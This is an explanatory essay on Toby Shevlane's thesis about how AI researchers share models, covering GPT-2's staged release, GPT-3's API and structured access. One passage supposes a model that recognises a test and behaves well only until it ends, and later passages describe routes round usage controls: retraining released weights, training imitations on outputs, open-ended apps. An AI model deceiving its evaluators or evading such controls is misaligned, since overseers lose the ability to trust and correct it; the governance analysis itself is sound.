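# Toby Shevlane's Thesis on How Scientists' Publication Choices Spread AI

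## The thesis, its question and its evidence

Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022) is an Oxford doctoral thesis about how artificial intelligence (AI) researchers share what they make, and about early attempts to factor the risk of harm to society into decisions about sharing. It starts from an unusual feature of the field, which is that researchers who publish on a new AI system often release the working system itself, whereas a biologist who publishes on a new species of beetle releases a description and perhaps some photographs.

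Researchers share their code and models for respectable scientific reasons. A typical project takes a familiar kind of neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers), changes something about its design or training, and measures whether the new version does better on standard tests such as reading comprehension. The researchers describe the work in a paper and post their code, which Shevlane compares to a biologist's lab notebook, so that other scientists can check it. They often post the trained model too, because a written description can't capture everything about it. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and build it into something else. Shevlane calls these usable by-products artefacts, and writes that they travel with a kind of "diplomatic immunity". Colleagues treat them as findings and ask whether the accuracy figures hold up, even though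 some of them are closer to machines. In the thesis's subtitle, "proliferation" refers to the spread of a capability to more people, whether they download it, copy it or rebuild it themselves.

Shevlane worries most that if researchers one day build systems more intelligent than people, and publishing habits haven't changed, those systems will be released in the same way. Governments mostly regulate the sale and use of technology, so they would act only after the important choices had been made.

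The research question is narrower than this worry. Shevlane asks how risk becomes part of the rules by which the field shares its work. According to a table in the introduction, the thesis focuses mainly on how governance takes place, and secondarily on whether anyone can govern AI research as the field now stands. It leaves out why anyone should govern it and who should do so. So the thesis contains no sustained argument that AI is dangerous, and Shevlane treats risks as things that people in the field believe in and argue about. The final chapter is a little less restrained, and asks whether academic science is a suitable place for the most advanced systems.

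One companion paper to the thesis covers whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, and another covers "structured access", Shevlane's term for letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. A later paper addresses a question the thesis leaves aside, which is how a developer can tell that a particular model is dangerous. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing both whether a model has the abilities that extreme harm would require, such as skill at cyberattack or weapons design, and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths. Developers would use the results to decide whether to train or release a model and how tightly to secure it. They called such testing necessary but not sufficient, partly because a model that recognises a test might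 behave well only until it ends. They also warned that publishing test data and methods for drawing out a dangerous ability could help someone else produce it.

### Knowledge-control regimes

Shevlane borrows his main concept, the knowledge-control regime, from Stephen Hilgartner, a Cornell scholar of science and technology whose 2017 book *Reordering Life* is about the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA. Hilgartner uses the term for a social and technical arrangement that sorts people, places and things into categories and assigns entitlements and burdens over a piece of knowledge. For example, under therapist-patient confidentiality, the patient may repeat what was said in a session, but the therapist may not. Both law and custom can create such regimes.

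Hilgartner and Shevlane use the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld's terms to describe what people owe one another and what they are free to do. If one scientist has a right to see the data behind a published experiment, whoever published it has a duty to hand the data over. If a scientist is merely free to pass a result to a friend, which Hohfeld called a privilege, nobody else has a right to stop it.

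The genome project shows how such positions shift. The Bermuda Principles of 1996 required laboratories to put their sequence data into the public domain at once. That served the project, but as John Evans (2018) pointed out in a review of *Reordering Life*, it also let other teams download the data, write it up and take the credit. In 2003 the Fort Lauderdale Agreement gave the sequencing centres the first right to publish on the data they had submitted, according to Garcia Sancho Sanchez (2018), in another review of the book. Evans also pointed out that reformers cannot design such regimes freely and have to work with the practices they inherit, which matters a good deal for the AI case. Shevlane calls the thesis a simple extension of Hilgartner's study that adds one ingredient, risk.

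AI research already had two regimes of its own. The dominant one was conference publication. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the field's large general conferences, authors submit papers of around eight pages, reviewers judge them on scientific merit, and the organisers post the accepted ones online. After that, authors can demand only a citation from people who use their work. An author who dislikes what a company does with an idea would have to rely on something else, such as patent law, which researchers seldom use. In return, publication helps authors' careers. Job advertisements ask for first-author papers at named conferences, and both universities and company labs consider publications when they decide on promotions. Researchers also organise their working year around submission deadlines. All this favours small, quick, novel results that others can build on.

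The second regime was informal. Researchers posted code and models on sites such as GitHub, and reviewers viewed papers that linked to them favorably. For a small project the code is enough, because anyone can run it and get nearly the same model. Training a large model can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more, so the custom was to also post the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its maker's involvement. Researchers did not always share everything. Google and Facebook, for example, kept some of their datasets private.

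Neither regime gave risk any particular role. Shevlane goes further and argues that openness relieves researchers of responsibility. A lab that sold its model to chosen customers would soon face questions about who they were, whereas a lab that posts its model for everybody can stay ignorant of how it is used. It is plausible that openness makes this ignorance easy. The argument is weaker as an explanation of why researchers like openness, since the ones Shevlane asked usually gave another reason, that scientists need to check and extend each other's work.

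### How Shevlane gathered the evidence

The case study runs from 2019 to 2021 and has three episodes. OpenAI, a San Francisco lab, released its text-generating model GPT-2 in stages; it then offered the larger GPT-3 only through an interface; and AI conferences, especially NeurIPS, began to review papers on ethical grounds. Shevlane treats these as one case because the same people recur and lessons from one attempt informed the next. The three attempts met similar difficulties, which gives Shevlane some added confidence. That confidence should probably be modest, because one lab made two of the three attempts and all three took place in the same community, so they are far from independent. Shevlane does not claim that the findings apply to other sciences.

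The main evidence is 42 interviews with 37 people, most of them about an hour long. Some interviewees had designed the new arrangements and others were subject to them, and they came from both universities and company labs. Shevlane met some at conferences and reached others by taking addresses from published papers and writing to the authors in bulk. The evidence also includes thousands of tweets from the English-speaking research community, with a network graph used to find researchers the collection had missed, and many public documents, such as company blogs, job adverts and forum threads. Shevlane sorted all of it by theme and adjusted the themes as material came in. This approach seems to have allowed for unexpected findings, since Shevlane had expected to write about secrecy, and had read up on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, before finding that people in the field put far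 more effort into producing knowledge about risk than into hiding anything.

Most of the researchers who got those bulk emails never answered. Shevlane thinks the ones who did were probably more interested than their colleagues in risk or in publishing. A few who declined said they did not think about such things and would rather get on with their research. The interviews therefore cannot show how common any opinion was, and if anything they make the field look more preoccupied with risk than it was. Some interviewees seemed to take Shevlane for something like a journalist and defended the existing system, which Shevlane treated as useful data.

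Shevlane gives most interviewees pseudonyms, including many who had agreed to be named. Garcia Sancho Sanchez complained that pseudonyms make Hilgartner's story hard to follow in places. In Shevlane's thesis, they make it hard to judge how much weight to give a quotation, because readers need to know whether the person dismissing a policy had a competing model to release.

The evidence about the companies has a larger gap, because Shevlane did not have free access to OpenAI's internal deliberations. Shevlane presents the thesis as a study of the field, arguing that no single lab can change the field's rules alone. This is reasonable, but two of the three main chapters begin with OpenAI's decisions, and the reasons for them come largely from what its staff chose to tell an interviewer or the public. The evidence is much better on how the new arrangements worked and what objections they met.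 Shevlane collected it during the events, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Shevlane also declares a conflict of interest. On 25 April 2022 he joined DeepMind, an AI lab whose parent company, Alphabet, has a commercial stake in the kinds of technology he studied. Two of his interviewees worked at DeepMind and two more elsewhere in Alphabet. He had finished the draft before starting the job, but made additions afterwards in response to his supervisor and examiners. The conflict matters most for the final chapter, which raises the idea of moving AI development out of academic science and into companies, and less for the description of the three episodes. Shevlane has since left DeepMind, and Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) names him as a co-founder of Mantic, which builds AI forecasting tools.

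### Earlier fields that faced the same problem

Nuclear physicists worried about the dangers of publishing their research before AI researchers did. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war. A year later he had the idea of a neutron chain reaction, and he went on to urge other nuclear scientists not to publish on the subject. The US government then took over the research through the Manhattan Project and imposed strict secrecy.

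Computer security had its moment in 1988, when a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet and disrupted it. Researchers at Berkeley recovered the code, and the Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it. The department's research agency then paid for a new centre to coordinate defence against such programs. In 2011 the issue was bird flu. Two papers described how to make the H5N1 virus spread more easily between mammals, and a US federal advisory board recommended against publishing them, with the government's support. (The board changed its advice the following year, and both papers came out.)

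In each of these fields, a government intervened in what scientists published. No government did so in AI during the years Shevlane studied, though he allows that this may only be because it was still early. Cryptography, which the thesis mentions separately, suggests that government intervention may not be enough. From the 1970s onwards, the US government tried to restrain the spread of cryptographic research with export controls, but it struggled, and the matter became a dispute over free speech.

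The fields also differed in what people disagreed about. The physicists argued over whether a bomb was feasible. The virologists accepted that the virus was dangerous but argued over whether publication would help scientists watch for the worrying mutations in the wild more than it would help a terrorist. Security experts had a similar argument about software flaws, and many held that publicity pushed companies to fix their products faster. AI researchers still disagreed about the technology itself. Some saw a faulty tool that officials trusted too much, and others saw a technology on its way to surpassing human intelligence. They also had not settled whether to worry about the paper, the code or the model.

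### Control first, risk second

Shevlane's central hypothesis is that people generally resolved that last uncertainty by first asking which research outputs they could control in practice, and then identifying those as the source of the risk. One would expect them to work out which outputs are dangerous first, and then look for a way to control those.

OpenAI focused its precautions on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, which it could withhold because for a while nobody else had them. Yet some researchers who took risk seriously thought the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than the model. The paper showed that a very large model acquires impressive abilities when given enough data and computing power, and this may have sped up the whole field. People inside OpenAI had discussed this concern beforehand, and the lab held back its papers on the subject for some months before publishing them. Ideas are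 harder to contain than files, and researchers and labs have strong reasons to publish. The conferences, by contrast, controlled papers because every paper already had to go through peer review.

In the interviews, opponents of new rules said that control was futile, because other groups would soon rebuild any model a lab withheld, or because nobody could separate the good uses from the bad. They spent little time arguing that AI was harmless.

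If the hypothesis is right, risks that people see no way to act on will tend to drop out of the discussion. In a 2022 survey that Shevlane cites, 36 per cent of researchers found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war. But a NeurIPS organiser told him that speculation about such long-range dangers did not belong in the conference's impact statements, because it was not "an actionable exercise". Shevlane concludes that each new regime seems principled to the people working within it partly because it has left out the risks it cannot handle. A crude rule, such as delaying all of a lab's papers by a year, would look arbitrary by comparison but might fit the real danger better.

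The attention to models has another possible explanation. OpenAI reasoned that a malicious group would find the model the hardest part to make for itself, because training is expensive, and that is a judgement about risk as well as control. The lab would have guarded the weights under either explanation, so the fact that it did so doesn't favour one over the other. The GPT-3 paper is better evidence for Shevlane, because the lab was worried and published anyway, although a delay of some months suggests that the worry had some influence. Shevlane's claim about what people asked themselves first also depends on their private reasoning, and Shevlane had only limited access to OpenAI's. A weaker claim is easier to defend, that whatever people feared, the rules mostly addressed fears about something a lab could withhold or a reviewer could send back.

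## The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that learned to predict the next word of a text, which also enabled it to write. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019. When the researchers gave it two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story about a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It often took several attempts to get text this good, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water, but it wrote much more coherently than earlier systems. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version.

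The next nine months were in effect a field test of whether one lab could delay the spread of a capability that others knew how to reproduce.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced GPT-2, listed the misuses the lab feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. Staff had been worrying about misuse for months. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered colleagues urging OpenAI not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news in an airport about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for his colleagues, and more of them became worried.

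Cameron also said the decision was partly symbolic. Progress was fast, Cameron argued, and labs would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their publishing habits while caution still seemed laughable. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and called it an experiment.

Google partly influenced the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model design, Transformer-XL, and mentioned generating realistic, long articles as an exciting application. Cameron and others at OpenAI took this as a sign that Google was close to a similar model and would not be cautious. Holding a model back achieves little once somebody else has released an equivalent, and being first also gave OpenAI the chance to set the terms of the discussion.

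Success should be measured differently for each of these motives. If OpenAI mainly wanted to keep a text generator away from propagandists, it failed as soon as somebody posted a good copy. It could succeed in setting a precedent even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

### The releases and the copies

A language model's size is usually given as its number of weights, or parameters. OpenAI listed the three smaller versions of GPT-2 at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters in its first post, and at 124, 355 and 774 million in later documents. The figures below use the later counts.

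OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, with code for generating text from it, and withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger models. In May it released the 355-million version and a large collection of text written by all four models. The 774-million version followed on 20 August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the phrase "staged release" only in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of its stance.

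By then other people were building similar models. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, published Grover, which they had trained on news articles specifically to write fake ones. A user could steer it by supplying a headline and a web address, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team released the training code, the smaller generators and detectors for machine-written news. They held back the largest generator but would send it to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted them by Googling their names. The team released everything in September, reasoning that similar models were available by then.

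In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would post it online unless somebody changed his mind. He had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information, and the air of danger made the project more attractive to him. The work took him about 200 hours, and he estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him 80 per cent of what he needed. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, spoke to him the next day and explained how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned towards release. He then talked to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that labs with much more dangerous systems would one day need time to make them safe, and would be more likely to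 take it if the field was already used to caution. Leahy agreed at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

His model turned out to be much weaker than the original, so withholding it kept little out of circulation. The case is still interesting because he had no employer to stop him from releasing it, and he was persuaded by an argument about future systems after one about the present model had failed to convince him.

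Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their full-size replica of GPT-2. They posted it on 22 August, two days after OpenAI remarked that nobody had yet published one. It scored slightly below the largest GPT-2 on most tests and above the second largest. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same, and that withholding the model was therefore futile.

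In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was easier to direct than GPT-2. A user could, for example, ask for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum. Critics of OpenAI had argued that attackers would get little use from GPT-2 because it was hard to control, and CTRL weakened that argument. Salesforce's researchers justified the release partly by saying that other scientists needed to reproduce their results and that people working on defences needed the tools.

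### Who paid for the copies

Shevlane estimates the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, and Leahy put his own at about $43,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth of computing because they trained ten models to compare different approaches. That averages $50,000 per model, the top of Shevlane's range. The first model turned out to be the best, so by Gokaslan's account most of the computing was wasted. One reader of the students' post objected that "you can too" applied only to people with a spare half a million. Gokaslan thought that somebody could do it for under $10,000 by training one model slowly, over more than a month, though this assumes getting it right the first time, which Leahy failed to do.

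Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing power through a programme for researchers. Leahy had nearly given up because the machines he was using lacked the memory for such a large model. When the programme's staff asked him for feedback, he mentioned the problem, and they offered him a far bigger system. Grover and CTRL also ran on Google's cloud.

Google was promoting its own chips, called TPUs, against the graphics chips sold by NVIDIA. Programmers have to write a large model's code for a particular kind of chip, so anyone who built on a TPU version of GPT-2 would probably keep renting TPUs. Gokaslan said the cloud team wanted more papers showing what its chips could do. It also asked him and Cohen to publish quietly, because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention. This is a student's account of Google's motives, but it is more convincing than Leahy's theory that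 somebody at Google found the whole thing funny. NVIDIA had a similar incentive, and in August it published code for training even larger models on its hardware. Both companies were much richer than OpenAI and stood to gain from the copying of GPT-2 that OpenAI was trying to slow.

### How long the delay lasted

Several organisations followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, said in May that it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that doing so would have been unfair after borrowing so much from GPT-2. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but held back out of respect for colleagues who disagreed. NVIDIA withheld the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron, and researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Google and Microsoft also withheld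 large language models in early 2020.

Shevlane thinks that companies found this easier than universities because they have managers who can block a release, and policy and publicity staff who might want it blocked. That seems right but incomplete. He could not interview the researchers on several of these projects, and his account of NVIDIA's motives, and of Microsoft's for its largest model, comes from Cameron, who had reason to believe that OpenAI's example had mattered. A company may also keep a model simply because it is valuable.

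Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about 4 to 7 months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The dates fit the upper end of this range better. The Brown model appeared just over six months after the February announcement, and CTRL and the largest Grover model appeared after about seven. Four months after the announcement was mid-June, when nobody had yet posted a comparable model. The lower figure makes more sense if Shevlane was allowing for the possibility that an attacker could have obtained the largest Grover model in late May by writing a plausible email.

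The range also applies only to people who had to wait for a download. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so an organisation with money and skilled staff could have built its own version well before then.

### The identification problem

A lab that wants to stage a release has to identify a capability of its model that is both dangerous and new. If the capability is already widely available, holding the model back achieves nothing. Shevlane calls this the identification problem, and OpenAI would have faced it even if nobody had copied GPT-2.

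Novelty is hard to define in a field whose conferences reward small, quick results. A team of 50 that spent three years on one project would get a single paper from it, and each member would get very little credit. One researcher mocked OpenAI on Twitter by pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a certain test by 0.8 and adding, "So it's dangerous now." The test measures perplexity, which is roughly how unsure a model is about each next word, so a lower score is better. The figure was correct: GPT-2 had scored 17.48, and the previous best was 18.3. But OpenAI also reported a perplexity of 8.6 on another test, LAMBADA, where the previous best was 99. GPT-2 was a small advance or a very large one depending on the test, and neither test measured whether it could write a believable page of fake news.

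The need for novelty also affected which dangers OpenAI talked about. Language models can sort and search text as well as write it, which makes them useful for surveillance. Google's earlier model BERT could do much of that about as well as GPT-2, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference, and OpenAI concentrated on the dangers of generated text. This fits Shevlane's hypothesis that people tend to locate the risk in whatever they can control.

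Credit was at issue too, because a lab that announces a dangerous new ability is also announcing an achievement. University researchers already resented how well company labs publicised their papers. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, who claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get into the news. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl said that OpenAI stood to gain from withholding the model because doing so made it look more impressive and stopped anyone from replicating the work.

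Riedl had a point, because outsiders could not check the claim of danger without the model. Cameron's account suggests that people inside OpenAI were really worried, but they may also have wanted attention, and a sceptic in February 2019 had no way to tell the two motives apart. Tests for dangerous abilities, like those Shevlane and others proposed in 2023, would at least give a lab evidence besides its own opinion, especially if outsiders ran them.

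### Whether defenders needed the model

OpenAI chose four outside research groups to study the larger models. They were at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for an approved project, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it for publication. Most other researchers had to wait along with the general public.

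Zellers and his colleagues had applied for access to GPT-2, but they built Grover because they thought OpenAI's offer was too limited for research. OpenAI offered them use of the second- or third-largest model through a demonstration page, without the weights or any way to change how the program picked each word. The last restriction mattered because OpenAI's method picked only from the most likely words, which makes the text easy for a detector to recognise, and an attacker would choose a better method.

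Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was in not releasing such models, because attackers would eventually build their own and defenders would have no way to counter them. Grover's performance seemed to support this view, since its largest version could recognise text by Grover models with 92 per cent accuracy. The team concluded that the best way to defend against a generator was to use the generator itself.

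In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) traced this argument to computer security, where publishing a flaw tends to help defenders because programmers can fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, drew on the same tradition. He had first criticised OpenAI by arguing that these models were not dangerous, but when his own team released CTRL, he accepted that they were and gave the danger as a reason for openness.

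Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the balance differs from field to field and depends on several factors. They discussed Grover mainly in connection with detection, but the other factors apply to it too.

| Factor | Why it matters | Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway | If so, publication adds little harm | Some governments probably could; many smaller groups lacked the money or the skill |
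| Whether attackers can understand and use it | A complete, easy tool helps more of them | The code and smaller models were public, and a headline was enough to steer them |
| Whether defenders would get it anyway, and can use it | If they would, publication adds little protection | Big platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers |
| How many more people will work on defences | More effort favours publication | Other groups soon tried Grover as a detector |
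| Whether a good defence exists | Without one, publication mostly helps attackers | Detectors work, but attackers can adapt to them |
| How cheaply the defence can spread | A costly defence protects few people | Each platform would have to run a detector and deal with false alarms |

The last two rows weaken Zellers's case the most. His team found that if they ran Grover's articles through the detector and threw away the ones it caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Attackers could therefore use a public detector to filter their output. More generally, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch those the way a programmer patches software.

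They also reject the argument that publication does no harm because somebody else will publish soon. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer to the Brown students, whose reasoning would lead everybody to publish. It is less useful to a lab whose rivals have already decided to publish, since by withholding its work the lab would lose the benefits of publishing and protect nobody.

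They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of open science. They also do not measure any of the factors, so someone with more faith in detectors could fill in the same table and conclude in favour of release.

OpenAI's experiments raised a different doubt about Grover. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, built a detector from RoBERTa, a model not designed for writing text. It recognised the full GPT-2's output with about 95 per cent accuracy, and RoBERTa detectors consistently did better than those built from a GPT-2 of equivalent size. This suggests that defenders may need a large sample of a model's output more than the model itself, and OpenAI had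 published such a sample in May. Zellers's complaint still has some force, because accuracy depended heavily on the method used to choose each word, and outsiders without the model could study only the methods OpenAI had used.

A detector working alone needs more than 95 per cent accuracy. OpenAI thought that a practical system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million. At 0.01 per cent, it would flag 100.

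Shevlane nevertheless concedes that poor access for researchers weakened the staged release. The Brown students, like the Grover team, had wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and built their own version after failing to get the model from OpenAI. So restrictions meant to slow the model's spread gave skilled people a reason to recreate it. OpenAI struggled to give researchers access largely because it did not trust university labs to keep the weights secure.

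### What OpenAI learned about misuse

Staged release was supposed to let OpenAI learn from the smaller models before it released the larger ones. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report that the staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of the technology. In November OpenAI announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

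This doesn't show that the model was safe. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they would learn little about governments or sophisticated criminals by watching public forums. Those groups were the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse, and the researchers knew that several governments had experimented with language models. For most of the period, people also could not download the full model. OpenAI would have seen much the same thing if GPT-2 was harmless, if the delay had worked, or if misuse was happening out of sight. Nine months is also a short time, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable.

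OpenAI's partners produced better evidence about what the model could do. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. In one group, 72 per cent found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

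The Cornell team also scored the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model, which was sensible given that the 774-million version was already public. It also said that it wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for other developers. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the copies already in circulation had also contributed to the decision.

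Solaiman and colleagues thought low-skilled attackers would become a more serious threat once someone offered an easy public interface for producing text in bulk. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an interface.

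## Access to GPT-3 through an interface, and structured access

OpenAI's researchers posted the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. In June the company opened a trial version of its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let customers' software send text to the model and receive text back. People could also type into a web page. The interface was easy to use, and because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, the company could see what people were doing with it and stop them.

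GPT-3 suited this arrangement because people could give it a new task by describing it. For example, a user could type an English word with its French translation, then a second English word, and the model would try to translate the second word. Earlier models usually needed extra training for each task, so developers wanted their own copy to train. GPT-3 was also too big for most people to run. Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as an undergraduate, estimated that the hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

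Shevlane describes the release of GPT-3 as a strategy with two parts. First, no equivalent model can be available as a free download, because people would use that instead. Second, the developer has to control what people do through the interface, which is the only remaining way to use the model. Shevlane adds that OpenAI may not have planned it this way. The API began in early 2020 as a tool for the lab's own researchers, and staff soon noticed that it might sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron, the senior employee, admitted to "a slight incentive" to make some money.

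### The compute barrier

The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it also took over 100 times as much computing power, or compute, and cost about $5 million. Shevlane calls the resulting protection against copying a "compute moat".

Leahy tested it as a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose collective trying to build an open GPT-3. He now favoured release because he wanted researchers without much money to be able to study the inside of large models before more dangerous ones arrived. Rebuilding GPT-2 had mostly meant plugging parts together. GPT-3 would not fit on a single chip, so the group had to split it across many machines, which Leahy thought took five to ten good engineers.

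Hardware was a bigger problem for EleutherAI than engineering. Google's free programme, which had supplied the copiers of GPT-2, could not provide enough chips, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the chips if EleutherAI would test them. A global chip shortage delayed the deliveries. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. At that point GPT-3 was still almost nine times larger and had no open equivalent, whereas the full GPT-2 had been copied after about six months.

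The barrier also depended on what richer developers did. Cohere and AI21 trained similar models and sold access through APIs under similar rules. DeepMind and Huawei kept their models private, as did Microsoft and NVIDIA with one they had built together. Shevlane points out that the strategy can work without a monopoly if everyone with a comparable model restricts access to it. That is still a demanding condition, since a single company could break it by posting its model's weights.

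### How OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3

At first people had to join a waiting list. From November 2021 anyone in a supported country could sign up, but companies still needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3. Staff checked the plan against published rules, which prohibited deceptive and political products, targeted advertising, automatic posting to social media, and conversations in sensitive settings such as psychiatry. The rules also excluded products that were too open-ended, because an app that passed any request straight to GPT-3 would let its users get around the other rules. Staff could ask for changes, such as making users log in, and they offered developers tools, including a filter for toxic text.

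After a customer launched a product built on GPT-3, OpenAI monitored what the product did. By March 2021, GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, so automatic classifiers did most of the monitoring, including one that checked for political text. Staff also tried out products themselves. If a customer broke the rules, OpenAI could cut off access, and the customer would have no copy of the model to keep using.

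Two incidents give some idea of how well this worked. In April 2021, OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexually explicit stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter. Players complained that the filter also caught innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and that the monitoring invaded their privacy.

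The other incident went less well for OpenAI. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate, used GPT-3 to write roughly one self-help blog post a day for two weeks, passing them off as human work. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr had no GPT-3 account, so he got a PhD student to run his prompts. He stopped by choice, without OpenAI intervening. As he told Shevlane, nothing in the posts themselves looked like misuse. The deception lay in where he put them, which OpenAI could not see.

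So the system could catch text that was itself objectionable, but it missed a deception that used harmless text. There is little evidence beyond this. OpenAI published no breakdown of how people were using GPT-3, which Shevlane calls a missed opportunity, and most of what he knows about the monitoring comes from the staff who ran it.

Shevlane argues more convincingly that the API gave OpenAI more options than staged release had. With GPT-2, the lab could only release a model or hold it back, whereas the API let it block one use of GPT-3, allow the rest, and change its mind later. A staff member whom Shevlane calls Robin said that OpenAI had anticipated problems with political content but not the AI Dungeon problem. If users had downloaded the model, the lab would have learned about such a problem too late to do much. Shevlane acknowledges that banning a use the lab had previously allowed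 means losing paying customers, though in the AI Dungeon case OpenAI asked for a filter and kept the customer.

Finer controls also seem to have led OpenAI to list more risks. The GPT-3 guidelines treated medical diagnosis, extracting personal information and sorting tweets by political sentiment as risky, none of which had come up in the worries about GPT-2. Shevlane thinks this supports his hypothesis that people concentrate on the risks they can act on, since GPT-2 could probably have done many of the same things. He admits that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had had longer to think, either of which could explain the longer list.

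The API brought GPT-3 publicity that OpenAI had tried to avoid. Its researchers had deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull, with many graphs and much discussion of the model's weaknesses, and the company had published no blog post about it. Then in mid-July early customers began to share what GPT-3 could do, especially its ability to write working software. Tweets about GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. Even if OpenAI policed its customers well, anyone who feared that other labs would learn from GPT-3 how to build bigger models had reason to regret the API.

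### The structured access proposal

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned the GPT-3 arrangement into a general proposal. Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which must prevent harmful use, deliberate or not, and stop the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. He compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order, which keep the printers themselves and screen orders because a customer could in theory want the DNA for a weapon.

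Developers can restrict how a model is used by changing the model itself or by controlling access to it. To prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would make the model worse for everyone, or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. A developer can also approve a product with a narrow purpose. A mathematics chatbot might insert each question into a template that includes examples of the model declining to discuss other subjects. The API's owner could see if the chatbot's makers later stopped using the template.

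Controls on how a model is used are not much use if people can undo them. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to do what its maker had trained it to avoid, and even without the weights, someone can train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. OpenAI limited how much each customer could use GPT-3 partly for this reason, and by default it showed only the model's five most likely choices for each next word.

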